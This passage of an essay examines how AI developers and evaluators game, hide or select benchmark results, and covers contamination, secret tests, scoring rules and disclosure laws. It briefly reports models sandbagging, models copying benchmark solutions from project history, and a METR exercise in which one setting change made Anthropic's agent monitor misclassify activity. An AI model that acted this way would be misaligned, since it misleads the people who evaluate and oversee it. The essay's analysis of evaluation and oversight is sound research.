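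Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, compared with 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic. A paper about bias will naturally describe its bias test in detail, while a developer's report gets a zero for every topic it skips. The trend over time is stronger evidence. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for reports released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those from the third quarter of 2025, even though measuring energy use had not become harder.

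One interviewee from a company said the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Both plainly admit to strategic silence, but they are anonymous individuals discussing subjects on which a good result wins few customers. Energy figures would also help outsiders estimate what a model costs to run, and the agency game gives developers a separate reason to hide that cost. None of the interviewees quoted in the paper mentioned this reason.

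The same interviews support the more mundane explanations for other gaps. People described a lack of staff and agreed methods, and the time it takes to design a new evaluation. Reuel and colleagues therefore separate topics that developers find hard to measure, such as privacy and the working conditions of people who label data, from those that developers once reported and then dropped. This distinction is also useful for capability scores. A company that has never published its elicitation settings may not have a convenient way to do so, but it can't give that reason for omitting a score it published for its last model.

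An interviewee told the researchers that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". A large customer can create the first two reasons by refusing to buy until it sees an evaluation's result.

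## Can secret or random tests change what developers train for?

A developer that publishes every score honestly may still have trained its model mainly for the tests it expected to report. The scores are then accurate but a poor guide to anything else the model does. Evaluators can try to prevent this by keeping developers unsure what the next test will contain.

### Rewarding only what a test measures

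Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, illustrated the problem with teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Critics of such pay argued that teachers would drill the basic skills on standardised tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication. In the model, an agent divides limited attention among several tasks, so a reward for one draws attention away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the reward for the measurable task should be. A fixed wage is sometimes best, even if the test scores are accurate and teachers respond strongly to incentives.

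An AI developer also has limited computing power, data and staff time. If it puts more of them into programming because buyers and investors reward a programming score, it has less left for translation into rarely spoken languages, which few leaderboards cover.

The remedies in the paper don't suit AI well. An evaluator can't put developers on a fixed wage, because the market will reward high scores anyway. Another remedy is to split the job. A school can have one teacher drill basic skills for performance pay and another teach everything else for a salary, but a general-purpose model combines all its skills in one product.

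### Seeing the questions and practising for them

Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test. Drilling students in the tested skills is a different practice, although both raise scores.

When test questions or their solutions get into a model's training data, researchers call it contamination. It can happen by accident, because developers collect much of their data from the web. Developers can also use knowledge of the evaluation tasks in training, for example to choose practice problems, without including the test questions themselves. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing term for this equivalent of drilling students for an exam, "training on the test task".

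Drilling can make a model better at the tested task, so the score may be accurate for that task. But it misleads readers who take it as evidence of wider ability, as the scores of models trained on Arena's questions would have done.

Branford and Kraft point out that practice examples chosen to resemble the test closely can have much the same effect as memorising it. The two problems still need different defences, because new questions of the same kind will expose a model that has memorised the old ones but not one that has practised that kind of question.

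### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark that OpenAI stopped using in early 2026, had both problems. It has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model gets a description of a real issue and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older one, and 93 software developers helped vet it, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*.

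The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. The most common fault was that the hidden tests required details the task description never mentioned, such as the name of a function. A model that solved every other task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, so the leading models had little room left to improve legitimately.

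OpenAI first noticed signs of contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that it considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's written reasoning gave the approximate software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes from memory. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

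This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI didn't say how many, or how much this had raised their scores. GPT-5 had the correct fixes while it asked its questions, so it could have given hints, though OpenAI checked the strongest examples for this. The models could have seen the tasks without anyone cheating, since many developers train on the public code the tasks came from.

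The benchmark was also narrow. Brand and Denain, who reviewed it for Epoch AI, called it one of the best public tests of coding agents but noted its focus on simple bug fixes in familiar projects. METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review solutions that had passed the automatic tests, and found that the maintainers would have rejected many of these solutions. A developer that trains its model to pass such tests has little reason to teach it what else a maintainer wants.

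OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the withdrawal to 8 July.

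OpenAI's AI-assisted review counted 27.4% of the tasks as broken, so the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed broken tasks making up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Tasks with overly lenient tests made up only 4.1%, so they can explain only about half of those passes. The rest must have come from good guesses, memory or looking up the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded history. Much of the rise in scores was probably real, since models were improving quickly at programming, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

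OpenAI now favours tests that experts write privately. This keeps the questions off the web, but it doesn't change a developer's incentives if the developer commissions the test or holds a copy, as OpenAI did with most of FrontierMath.

### What a fixed public test can't reward

Truong and colleagues ask how an evaluator could get a developer to improve skills the evaluator hasn't thought of testing. In their game, every task has a weight, μ, for how much it matters to society, for example how often people need it. The evaluator wants the best weighted average performance over all tasks, including those it has never heard of, while the developer wants only the highest published score.

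They prove that no fixed, public set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome if some tasks are missing from it. Suppose a model falls short of the top score on the public tasks but does an unlisted task better than any other model. If that task matters more than everything on the list, society would want that model, but the developer would have no reason to build it. This is a worst case, and a public test may work well if the skills it rewards carry over to other tasks. But the evaluator can't confirm that they carry over without knowing the other tasks.

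Suppose programming and translation matter equally, and a developer can give its model any skill levels between 0 and 1 whose squares add up to no more than 1. (The paper's simulation uses the same kind of limit.) If the public test covers only programming, the developer builds a model with 1 in programming and 0 in translation, an average of 0.5. An even split would give about 0.71 in each.

### Why one random task can do better

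Suppose the evaluator keeps its list secret. After the developer finishes its model, the evaluator draws one task at random from the list and publishes the model's score on it. A developer that thinks programming and translation are equally likely to be drawn expects a score of 0.5 from a specialised model and 0.71 from a balanced one, so it builds the balanced one.

Keeping the list of tests secret works even if the evaluator has no translation test, because the developer doesn't know what is on the list and prepares for one anyway. In the agency game, a developer profits because the evaluator doesn't know about its internal tests. Here, the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows and so uses those tests in training, even though the evaluator never learns that they exist.

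The developer's beliefs therefore determine how well the method works. Truong and colleagues prove that

society's loss ≤ 4B × TV(μ, π).

The loss is the difference between the best achievable weighted performance and that of the model the developer builds. B is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on any one task, which is 1 in the example. π is the set of probabilities the developer assigns to the tasks it might face. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that would have to move between tasks to turn π into μ. If the developer's beliefs match society's priorities exactly, both TV and the loss are zero.

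If the developer instead thinks there is an 80% chance of programming and a 20% chance of translation, TV is 0.3. It builds a model with 0.97 in programming and 0.24 in translation. The average is about 0.61, so society loses 0.10. The bound allows a loss of up to 1.2, which is impossible because the loss can't exceed B. For the same reason, the bound is informative only when TV is below a quarter. Tightening one step in the proof would halve the bound, but it would still be loose here.

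Random testing doesn't change how a developer trains for a task it has never thought of or is sure nobody will test. The developer also has to use a limited sample of tasks to estimate how well its model will do. The error in that estimate shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size, so the developer has a reason to use all its internal tests.

The theory also assumes that the developer cares only about its average score. In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) study a risk-averse agent who knows better than the principal which of two tasks is easier. Keeping the agent unsure which task will earn more reduces gaming but exposes the agent to more risk. A developer whose launch depended on one random task might refuse to take part, or want something in return for the risk.

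### Each test gives something away

A score based on one task is very noisy. An evaluator can average over k tasks instead, but the developer then sees more of what the evaluator tests. In the example, an evaluator with only programming tests will draw programming every time. If the developer starts with even odds and updates its beliefs as the paper assumes, three such draws raise the chance it gives to a programming test to 80%, and eventually it will train for little else.

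Truong and colleagues measure this leakage by the weight the developer gives to the tasks it has seen rather than to its original beliefs. After the developer has seen m tasks from a universe of N, that weight is m/(m + N). If N is 400 and the evaluator runs a test every week, the weight after a year is 34% with four tasks per test and 81% with 32.

The evaluator can limit the damage by changing what it tests. In the model, the evaluator finds a gap in its coverage each round, perhaps from users' complaints, and shifts a share ρ (rho) of the test towards tasks near that gap. Older observations then become less useful to the developer, and the weight levels off at k/(k + ρN). With four tasks per test and ρ = 0.1, the weight never rises above 9%.

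Developers can still train for a test when its old questions are replaced with new ones of the same kind. LiveBench, for example, updates its tasks every month from recent sources, which makes memorising answers less useful. But if the mix of skills stays the same, developers can learn that mix and train for it.

To choose k, the paper adds the variance of the score to the long-run leakage:

L(k) = σ²/k + k/(ρN + k),

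where σ (sigma) is how much a model's scores typically vary from task to task. The best k is σρN/(√(ρN) − σ). With 400 tasks and σ = 0.5, which fits pass-or-fail tasks that a model passes half the time, that gives about 3.4 tasks at a renewal rate of 0.1 and 4.7 at 0.2. The table shows how the total cost changes with k.

| Tasks per round | Cost of noise | Cost of leakage at ρ = 0.1 | Total at ρ = 0.1 | Total at ρ = 0.2 |
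|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.024 | 0.274 | 0.262 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.070 | 0.153 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.111 | 0.161 | 0.109 |
| 10 | 0.025 | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.136 |
| 32 | 0.008 | 0.444 | 0.452 | 0.294 |

An evaluator that renews its test faster can reveal more of it. But these numbers aren't practical advice. With three tasks, the score has a standard error of 29 percentage points, which is too large to choose between leading models. The formula gives so few tasks because it weights variance and leakage equally, which the theory doesn't require. If the evaluator weighted variance 25 times as heavily as leakage, the best k at a renewal rate of 0.1 would be about 26, with a standard error of about 10 points. Giving every model the same randomly drawn tasks would also cancel some of the noise in comparisons between them.

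### A simulation with real benchmark data

Truong and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated developer, using data from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They fitted a statistical model with eight underlying skills to the answers that 48 AI models gave to 13,542 questions. In the simulation, the developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills. The evaluator knew only four of them, so from a pool of 400 tasks it knew only the 90 that needed no other skills.

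The developer trained for the four visible skills however many tasks the evaluator published. With a random draw, a developer that knew all eight skills and had sampled enough tasks came close to the best result for society. The benefit shrank when the developer knew fewer skills or had sampled fewer tasks.

They also ran the game for 200 rounds, varying the number of tasks per round from 1 to 64 and the renewal rate from 0 to 0.2. Without renewal, society's loss kept growing, and it grew faster with more tasks per round. With renewal, it rose at first and then fell. The total loss varied about ninetyfold across the settings, and was greatest when the evaluator revealed many tasks and renewed them slowly. Many real benchmarks do both by default. The paper notes that HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year.

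The simulation supports the formula for k less well. At a renewal rate of 0.01, the formula gave 9.7 tasks, but the simulation did best with 3. At 0.1, the formula gave 11.5 and the simulation did best with 34, although the paper notes that a wide range of values did nearly as well. Both comparisons set σ at about 1.4, which is higher than is possible for scores between 0 and 1.

The questions and models' answers are real, but the developer is simulated and behaves as the theory assumes. Its budget is fixed, so it can put more into one skill only by putting less into others. Real developers can often improve several skills at once with more computing power or better methods, so they may have less reason to neglect untested ones. Nobody has measured what developers believe about evaluators' secret tests.

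### What secrecy costs

Outsiders can't easily check a secret test. Researchers could find the faults in SWE-bench Verified because its tasks were public. If a secret test had the same faults, developers would see their models fail without being able to find out why, and buyers would have to trust the evaluator. An evaluator could publish old tasks after retiring them, but that would also show developers what it tends to test.

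A test can also leak without anyone publishing it. An evaluator that tests a model on the developer's servers has to send the questions there. The developer may promise not to keep them, but the evaluator has no simple way to check.

A secret test may not help users even if it stays secret. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation of six kinds of participant in AI evaluation, with language models making their decisions. In the simulation, holding back part of a benchmark as a private test didn't always narrow the gap between scores and users' satisfaction. A secret test still rewards the wrong things if its tasks don't match users' needs well.

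### How many tasks must a developer rig?

An evaluator that prefers an open test can make narrow training less useful to developers by changing how it combines the results. Gordienko and colleagues calculate how many parts of a benchmark a developer would have to train on to put a given model in first place. They assume that training on a part raises the model's score on that part to 100% and changes nothing else.

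Many benchmarks rank models by their average score, so a developer can raise a model's rank by improving its results in a few weak subjects. Suppose a benchmark has ten subjects, the leader averages 80%, and another model averages 70% but scores only 40% and 45% on two of them. Learning all the answers to those two would add 115 points to its total, more than the 100-point gap between it and the leader.

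A model's mean win rate is instead the share of models it matches or beats on each task, averaged across tasks. Beating a rival by 50 points counts no more than beating it by one. If the leader beats 95% of models on every task and a typical model beats 50%, the typical model would have to train on at least 90% of the tasks to catch up, because training on a task can raise its win rate there only from 50% to 100%.

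The researchers compared four rules on two benchmarks, MMLU (57 subjects, with results for 22 models) and BIG-Bench Hard (24 reasoning tasks, with results for 4,507 models). The table shows how many subjects or tasks a developer would have to train on for the median model, and how many of the BIG-Bench Hard models could reach first place with ten tasks or fewer.

| Rule for combining scores | MMLU subjects needed | BIG-Bench Hard tasks needed | BIG-Bench Hard models needing ten tasks or fewer |
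|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 19% |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 15% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 6% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 3% |

Under pairwise majority, a model comes first if it does at least as well as each rival on at least half the tasks. A developer can therefore always win by training on half of them. This strategy also works when models are ranked by median score, because perfect scores on half the tasks are enough to reach any rival's median.

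The mean win rate resists rigging best in both cases, but it has other drawbacks. A model's position depends on which other models are on the leaderboard, so adding a new one can change the order of two old ones. Small differences in score can also move a model up or down several places. HELM originally used the mean win rate, but for these reasons it chose average scores for a new leaderboard in 2025. Pairwise majority compares any two models without regard to the others, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In both benchmarks, one model beat all the others, so there was no cycle at the top.

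Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the set of tasks that takes the least effort to rig under the mean win rate is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, since they found exact answers for both benchmarks with standard software.

Their assumptions favour the developer, because real training on leaked questions may raise scores only partly and can make a model worse at other tasks. A model already close to the top is more of a concern than the median model, because it needs to train on far fewer tasks to take first place under any scoring rule. On a leaderboard that uses average scores, a strong model could take first place by training on leaked questions from a few subjects. Using the mean win rate makes that harder, but even a leaderboard where a developer must train on 22 of the 24 tasks to win gives it no reason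 to work on a skill that none of the 24 requires.

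## Do independent testers and disclosure laws make results more reliable?

A better rule for combining scores doesn't help much if developers decide which scores reach the leaderboard. Outside testers, reporting laws and public records of tests each reduce developers' control over that choice without eliminating it.

| Remedy | Concealing a test | Garbling a result | Selecting results |
|---|---|---|---|
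| Outsiders run a known test on the released model | Prevented for that test | Prevented | Prevented, if they publish whatever they find |
| Outsiders work inside the company | Harder, because they may come across internal tests | Harder, because they can see the raw records | Still possible if the company can veto the report or withdraw |
| A law requires reports on certain risks | Harder for those risks | Still possible through vague summaries | Still possible through the choice of tests |
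| A law bans false statements | Still possible | Prevented only if the noisy result is passed off as exact | Still possible |
| Developers register tests in advance | Still possible for unregistered tests | Prevented if the plan fixes how to report the result | Prevented for registered tests |
| Developers log every run | Prevented for anyone who can read a complete log | Prevented for the same readers | Prevented for the same readers |

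### What outside testers get to see

Most outside testers send questions to a model over the internet and read its answers. They can check a published score if they know the developer's settings, but they can't find out which other tests the developer ran. They may also fail to notice when a model deliberately performs below its ability, which is known as sandbagging. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that wants European officials to have access to model weights and infrastructure, points out that METR described its own evaluation of OpenAI's o3 as "not robust to sandbagging by the model".

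*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators roughly the access that a company's own risk assessors have. The evaluators would usually work in the company's offices, where they could test internal systems, question staff and read documents, including evaluation transcripts and logs of how the company elicited its results. Outsiders lacked these records when they tried to explain why their scores were lower than the developer's. Evaluators who talk to staff every day may also hear about tests that outsiders didn't know to ask for.

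The first such assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. Charnock and colleagues report that METR considered this flaw very hard to spot without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed another bug less than 24 hours after METR found it. According to METR's *Updates*, a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, reported in October, also found new vulnerabilities.

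These exercises examined how companies monitor their models, not whether their published scores were right. They are good evidence that evaluators with access to a company's systems find faults that outsiders would miss. Such access might also turn up unflattering test results, depending on what the company lets evaluators read and publish.

### Who can stop a report

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to those models' unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided what non-public information METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report.

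However, the companies could withdraw without telling anyone at any time before they approved the use of their information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left. As in Dye's model, a developer with a bad result looks the same as one that never ran the test. Requiring companies to announce that an assessment has begun would let readers distinguish the two, even if companies could still block the findings.

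The companies could also redact non-public information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions but says its need for good working relationships influenced the pilot's design and METR's judgment calls.

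OpenAI had more control over the investigation of the Hugging Face incident in July and August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but METR (2026) says that OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The investigators could not query the model involved. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. Their visit grew from two days to six, and Charnock and colleagues put the cost of the AI-assisted analysis at roughly $400,000 in API credits.

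If a company can redact anything, it may remove mostly unfavourable details, and readers can't correct for that as they could for random noise. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies redact only sensitive information and that evaluators say whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They also recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly, without a developer veto.

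### Why developers agree more readily when less is published

Suppose hosting an assessment costs a developer $1 million, and the findings are worth $3 million to it because they help it prevent accidents. There is a 30% chance that the evaluators will find something embarrassing, which would cost the developer $10 million if it became public. If the findings stay private, the developer agrees to the assessment because it expects to gain $2 million. If the evaluators will publish everything, it refuses because the risk of embarrassment adds an expected cost of $3 million, which turns that gain into a $1 million loss.

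Charnock and colleagues discuss a compromise that lets the developer block the findings but still publishes the purpose and dates of the assessment. This protects the developer only if readers don't infer that the missing findings were bad. Readers should infer this, and if they do, the developer still loses the $10 million. But many people in the laboratory experiment on withheld numbers were not that suspicious, so the compromise might still persuade some developers to take part.

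Demand for good reports could also lead developers to agree. If a clean public report would win the developer $2 million of extra business, its expected gain from that business is $1.4 million. It would then come out $400,000 ahead under full publication, so it would agree.

Private assessments can make a company safer, as Anthropic's quick repair did, but they don't make its published results more reliable. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators' records can end up in court. In one case, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that volunteers for an assessment takes on a risk it could avoid by refusing.

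If the developer also chooses when assessments happen, it can invite evaluators in when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives staff time to tidy up beforehand. Charnock and colleagues prefer to have evaluators present permanently, like the inspectors stationed at American nuclear plants. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access.

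### Who pays the tester

METR relies on donations, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from the companies. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it doesn't need a developer's fee to survive.

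The tester needs developers' permission to see their internal systems, and the compromises in its pilot came from that dependence. More donations wouldn't remove the dependence, but a legal right of access might.

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* considers donations too unpredictable to support many evaluators and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. No single company could then punish an evaluator by cancelling its contract. But the companies could still agree to contribute too little and, if they controlled how the money was spent, favour less critical evaluators.

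### When evaluators earn money from the companies they rank

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* uses its simulated market to study what happens when an evaluator becomes a business. Six fictional developers can pay for several private submissions each round, and the evaluator publishes the best result. Developers that pay also get early access to new benchmarks, which moves their beliefs about the hidden scoring rule 70% of the way towards the truth. Some developers have a rich parent company that helps pay the fees.

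The researchers first ran the market 30 times with developers, funders and a regulator that followed fixed rules. When the evaluator charged fees, market concentration rose by an average of 0.041 on a scale where 1 is a monopoly. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. In two further runs, language models made the decisions, and concentration fell by an average of 0.029 instead.

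The language-model runs also contradicted the expectation that developers investing in safety would gain market share. A developer called Apex gained about 8 percentage points while cutting the share of its budget spent on safety by about 2 points. Average safety spending across the market also fell slightly. The researchers attribute Apex's gain to its ability to use the extra submissions and early access.

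In both runs, the gap between published scores and users' satisfaction widened by about 0.01. This is weak evidence about real evaluators, because the simulation is designed so that publishing the best of several noisy scores raises scores. The simulation is more useful as a warning against assuming we know who gains when evaluators sell access.

The paper compares such evaluators to the four biggest audit firms and to the credit-rating agencies that, before the 2008 financial crisis, took fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated. It uses these cases to show that the same conflict of interest exists elsewhere, but doesn't measure how much the fees changed the ratings. AI evaluations should be easier to correct than bond ratings, because anyone can rerun a public benchmark on a released model, whereas investors may have to wait years to learn that a rating was wrong.

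### Control of the test as market power

A developer can benefit from influencing a test even if everyone scores it honestly. Suppose model A gets 90% in programming and 60% in translation, and model B gets 70% and 85%. With equal weights, B wins 77.5% to 75%. If programming counts for 60% of the total, A wins 78% to 76%.

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that control over a benchmark's design is a form of market power. In their model, a developer can try to get a benchmark to give more weight to tasks that suit its AI model. It gains more from this effort when more depends on the score and when the benchmark's designers are easier to influence. They suggest that in practice, developers are more likely to influence which tasks are included and when a benchmark is retired. OpenAI had this kind of opportunity when it commissioned most of the original FrontierMath problems,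 but that doesn't show that it used the opportunity.

Independent tests are scarce because a good benchmark helps buyers, researchers and regulators who never pay for it. If a benchmark's producer earns 20 cents for every dollar of benefit to society, the producer stops improving the test once another dollar of spending would bring less than $5 of benefit. Developers have more to gain from a particular test than most of its other users, so they are an obvious source of funding.

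This argument is plausible but mostly theoretical. Esposito and Zhang assume that influence changes the weights, so it follows almost directly that developers will seek influence. Their data show that experts earn more for difficult evaluation tasks, which supports the claim that good tests are expensive, but the data don't measure how often developers capture those tests.

### What the laws require

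A law can require developers to grant what evaluators would otherwise have to negotiate for. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Charnock and colleagues quote a provision that signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. The Act allows the European Commission to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for offences that include giving misleading information in response to an official request.

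California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every quarter. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Developers may redact trade secrets and information whose publication would endanger security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

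A million dollars is a small sum for these companies. If a developer thought it had a one in ten chance of getting caught, the penalty alone would deter only lies worth less than $100,000. The damage to its reputation would probably matter more. New York's RAISE Act, which as of early December 2026 was due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has slightly stronger penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

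In Grossman's model, a ban on lying is enough to make the seller disclose the truth, because buyers know that the seller has the information and treat silence as bad news. California's rules come closer to these conditions than a voluntary system does, since officials know that developers have to report on certain risks. But a summary can be accurate and still too vague to be useful, and the developer largely decides which tests to run. The rules also concern catastrophic risk, so a developer that publishes only the best of 27 programming scores doesn't break them.

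Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. Developers can't opt out of the audit, but they still choose and pay the auditor, much as bond issuers chose and paid rating agencies. An auditor could also confirm that a company followed its own testing plan without assessing whether the tests were any good.

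The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would let officials demand code and model weights rather than rely on summaries alone. They could then run tests themselves, but only on systems they knew about.

### Registering tests and logging every run

Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials in advance, so that nobody can quietly drop a disappointing trial or change what it was meant to measure. AI developers could similarly register their tests in advance, listing the model version, benchmark, settings, number of attempts and how they will report the result.

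Registering a test before running it would make a developer decide whether to reveal the metric before it knows the result, as in Wang and colleagues' game, so it would gain nothing by waiting. But a developer that expects to do badly can choose not to register the test, so registration may lead developers to conceal metrics instead of selecting which results to report.

AI tests are also much easier to run in secret than clinical trials. A developer can try a benchmark in an afternoon, then register the test only if the score is good. New questions written after registration would prevent this, though the developer could still practise on similar ones.

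A log of every run would show how many attempts a developer made to get a result, including a result it wanted to be low. The model in the earlier example, which succeeds in a simulated cyberattack one time in five, has an 11% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. If the developer runs ten batches of ten attempts, it has a 68% chance of getting at least one batch with no successes, and it could publish only that batch to avoid extra safeguards. A complete log would show all 100 attempts and around 20 successes.

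The log has to be complete, but a developer could run some tests without recording them. An evaluator inside the company could compare the log with records of computing use, since every test takes some computing. But Charnock and colleagues note that METR found some developers track their internal computing use more thoroughly than others. A test of a few hundred questions would also be hard to spot among everything else a large company runs, so this check would work better for agent tests that use a lot of computing than for short quizzes.

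### Trade secrets, security and gaming

Developers can fairly object to making all these records public, because test settings can reveal valuable methods and even a list of planned tests may let rivals infer what a company is working on. A developer could instead register a cryptographic hash of its plan, as Anthropic did for many unfixed software flaws, and reveal the plan later. The registry would have to publish how many hashes each developer registered. Otherwise, a company could register twenty plans and reveal only the one that produced good results.

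Evaluators can also read sensitive material without taking it away. In American patent cases, experts may inspect a company's source code on secured computers, with every inspection logged and no copies removed. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar controls for AI companies, and a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor. A developer that refuses even supervised access needs a better reason than trade secrecy, especially if its own employees can join a competitor without a waiting period.

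Security is a more serious concern, since an evaluator that works with several companies is an attractive target. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR still had two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. Working on the developer's premises reduces this risk, because the evaluator doesn't have to send passwords or results over the internet.

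The risk of gaming justifies hiding live test questions, but not how a test works. Esposito and Zhang recommend protecting the questions while publishing the methods, the evaluators' qualifications and the checks for contamination. Readers could then see who wrote the test, who paid for it and how often its questions change. Disclosing the number of private attempts behind a score wouldn't help a developer with the next test, so the risk of gaming is no reason to withhold it.
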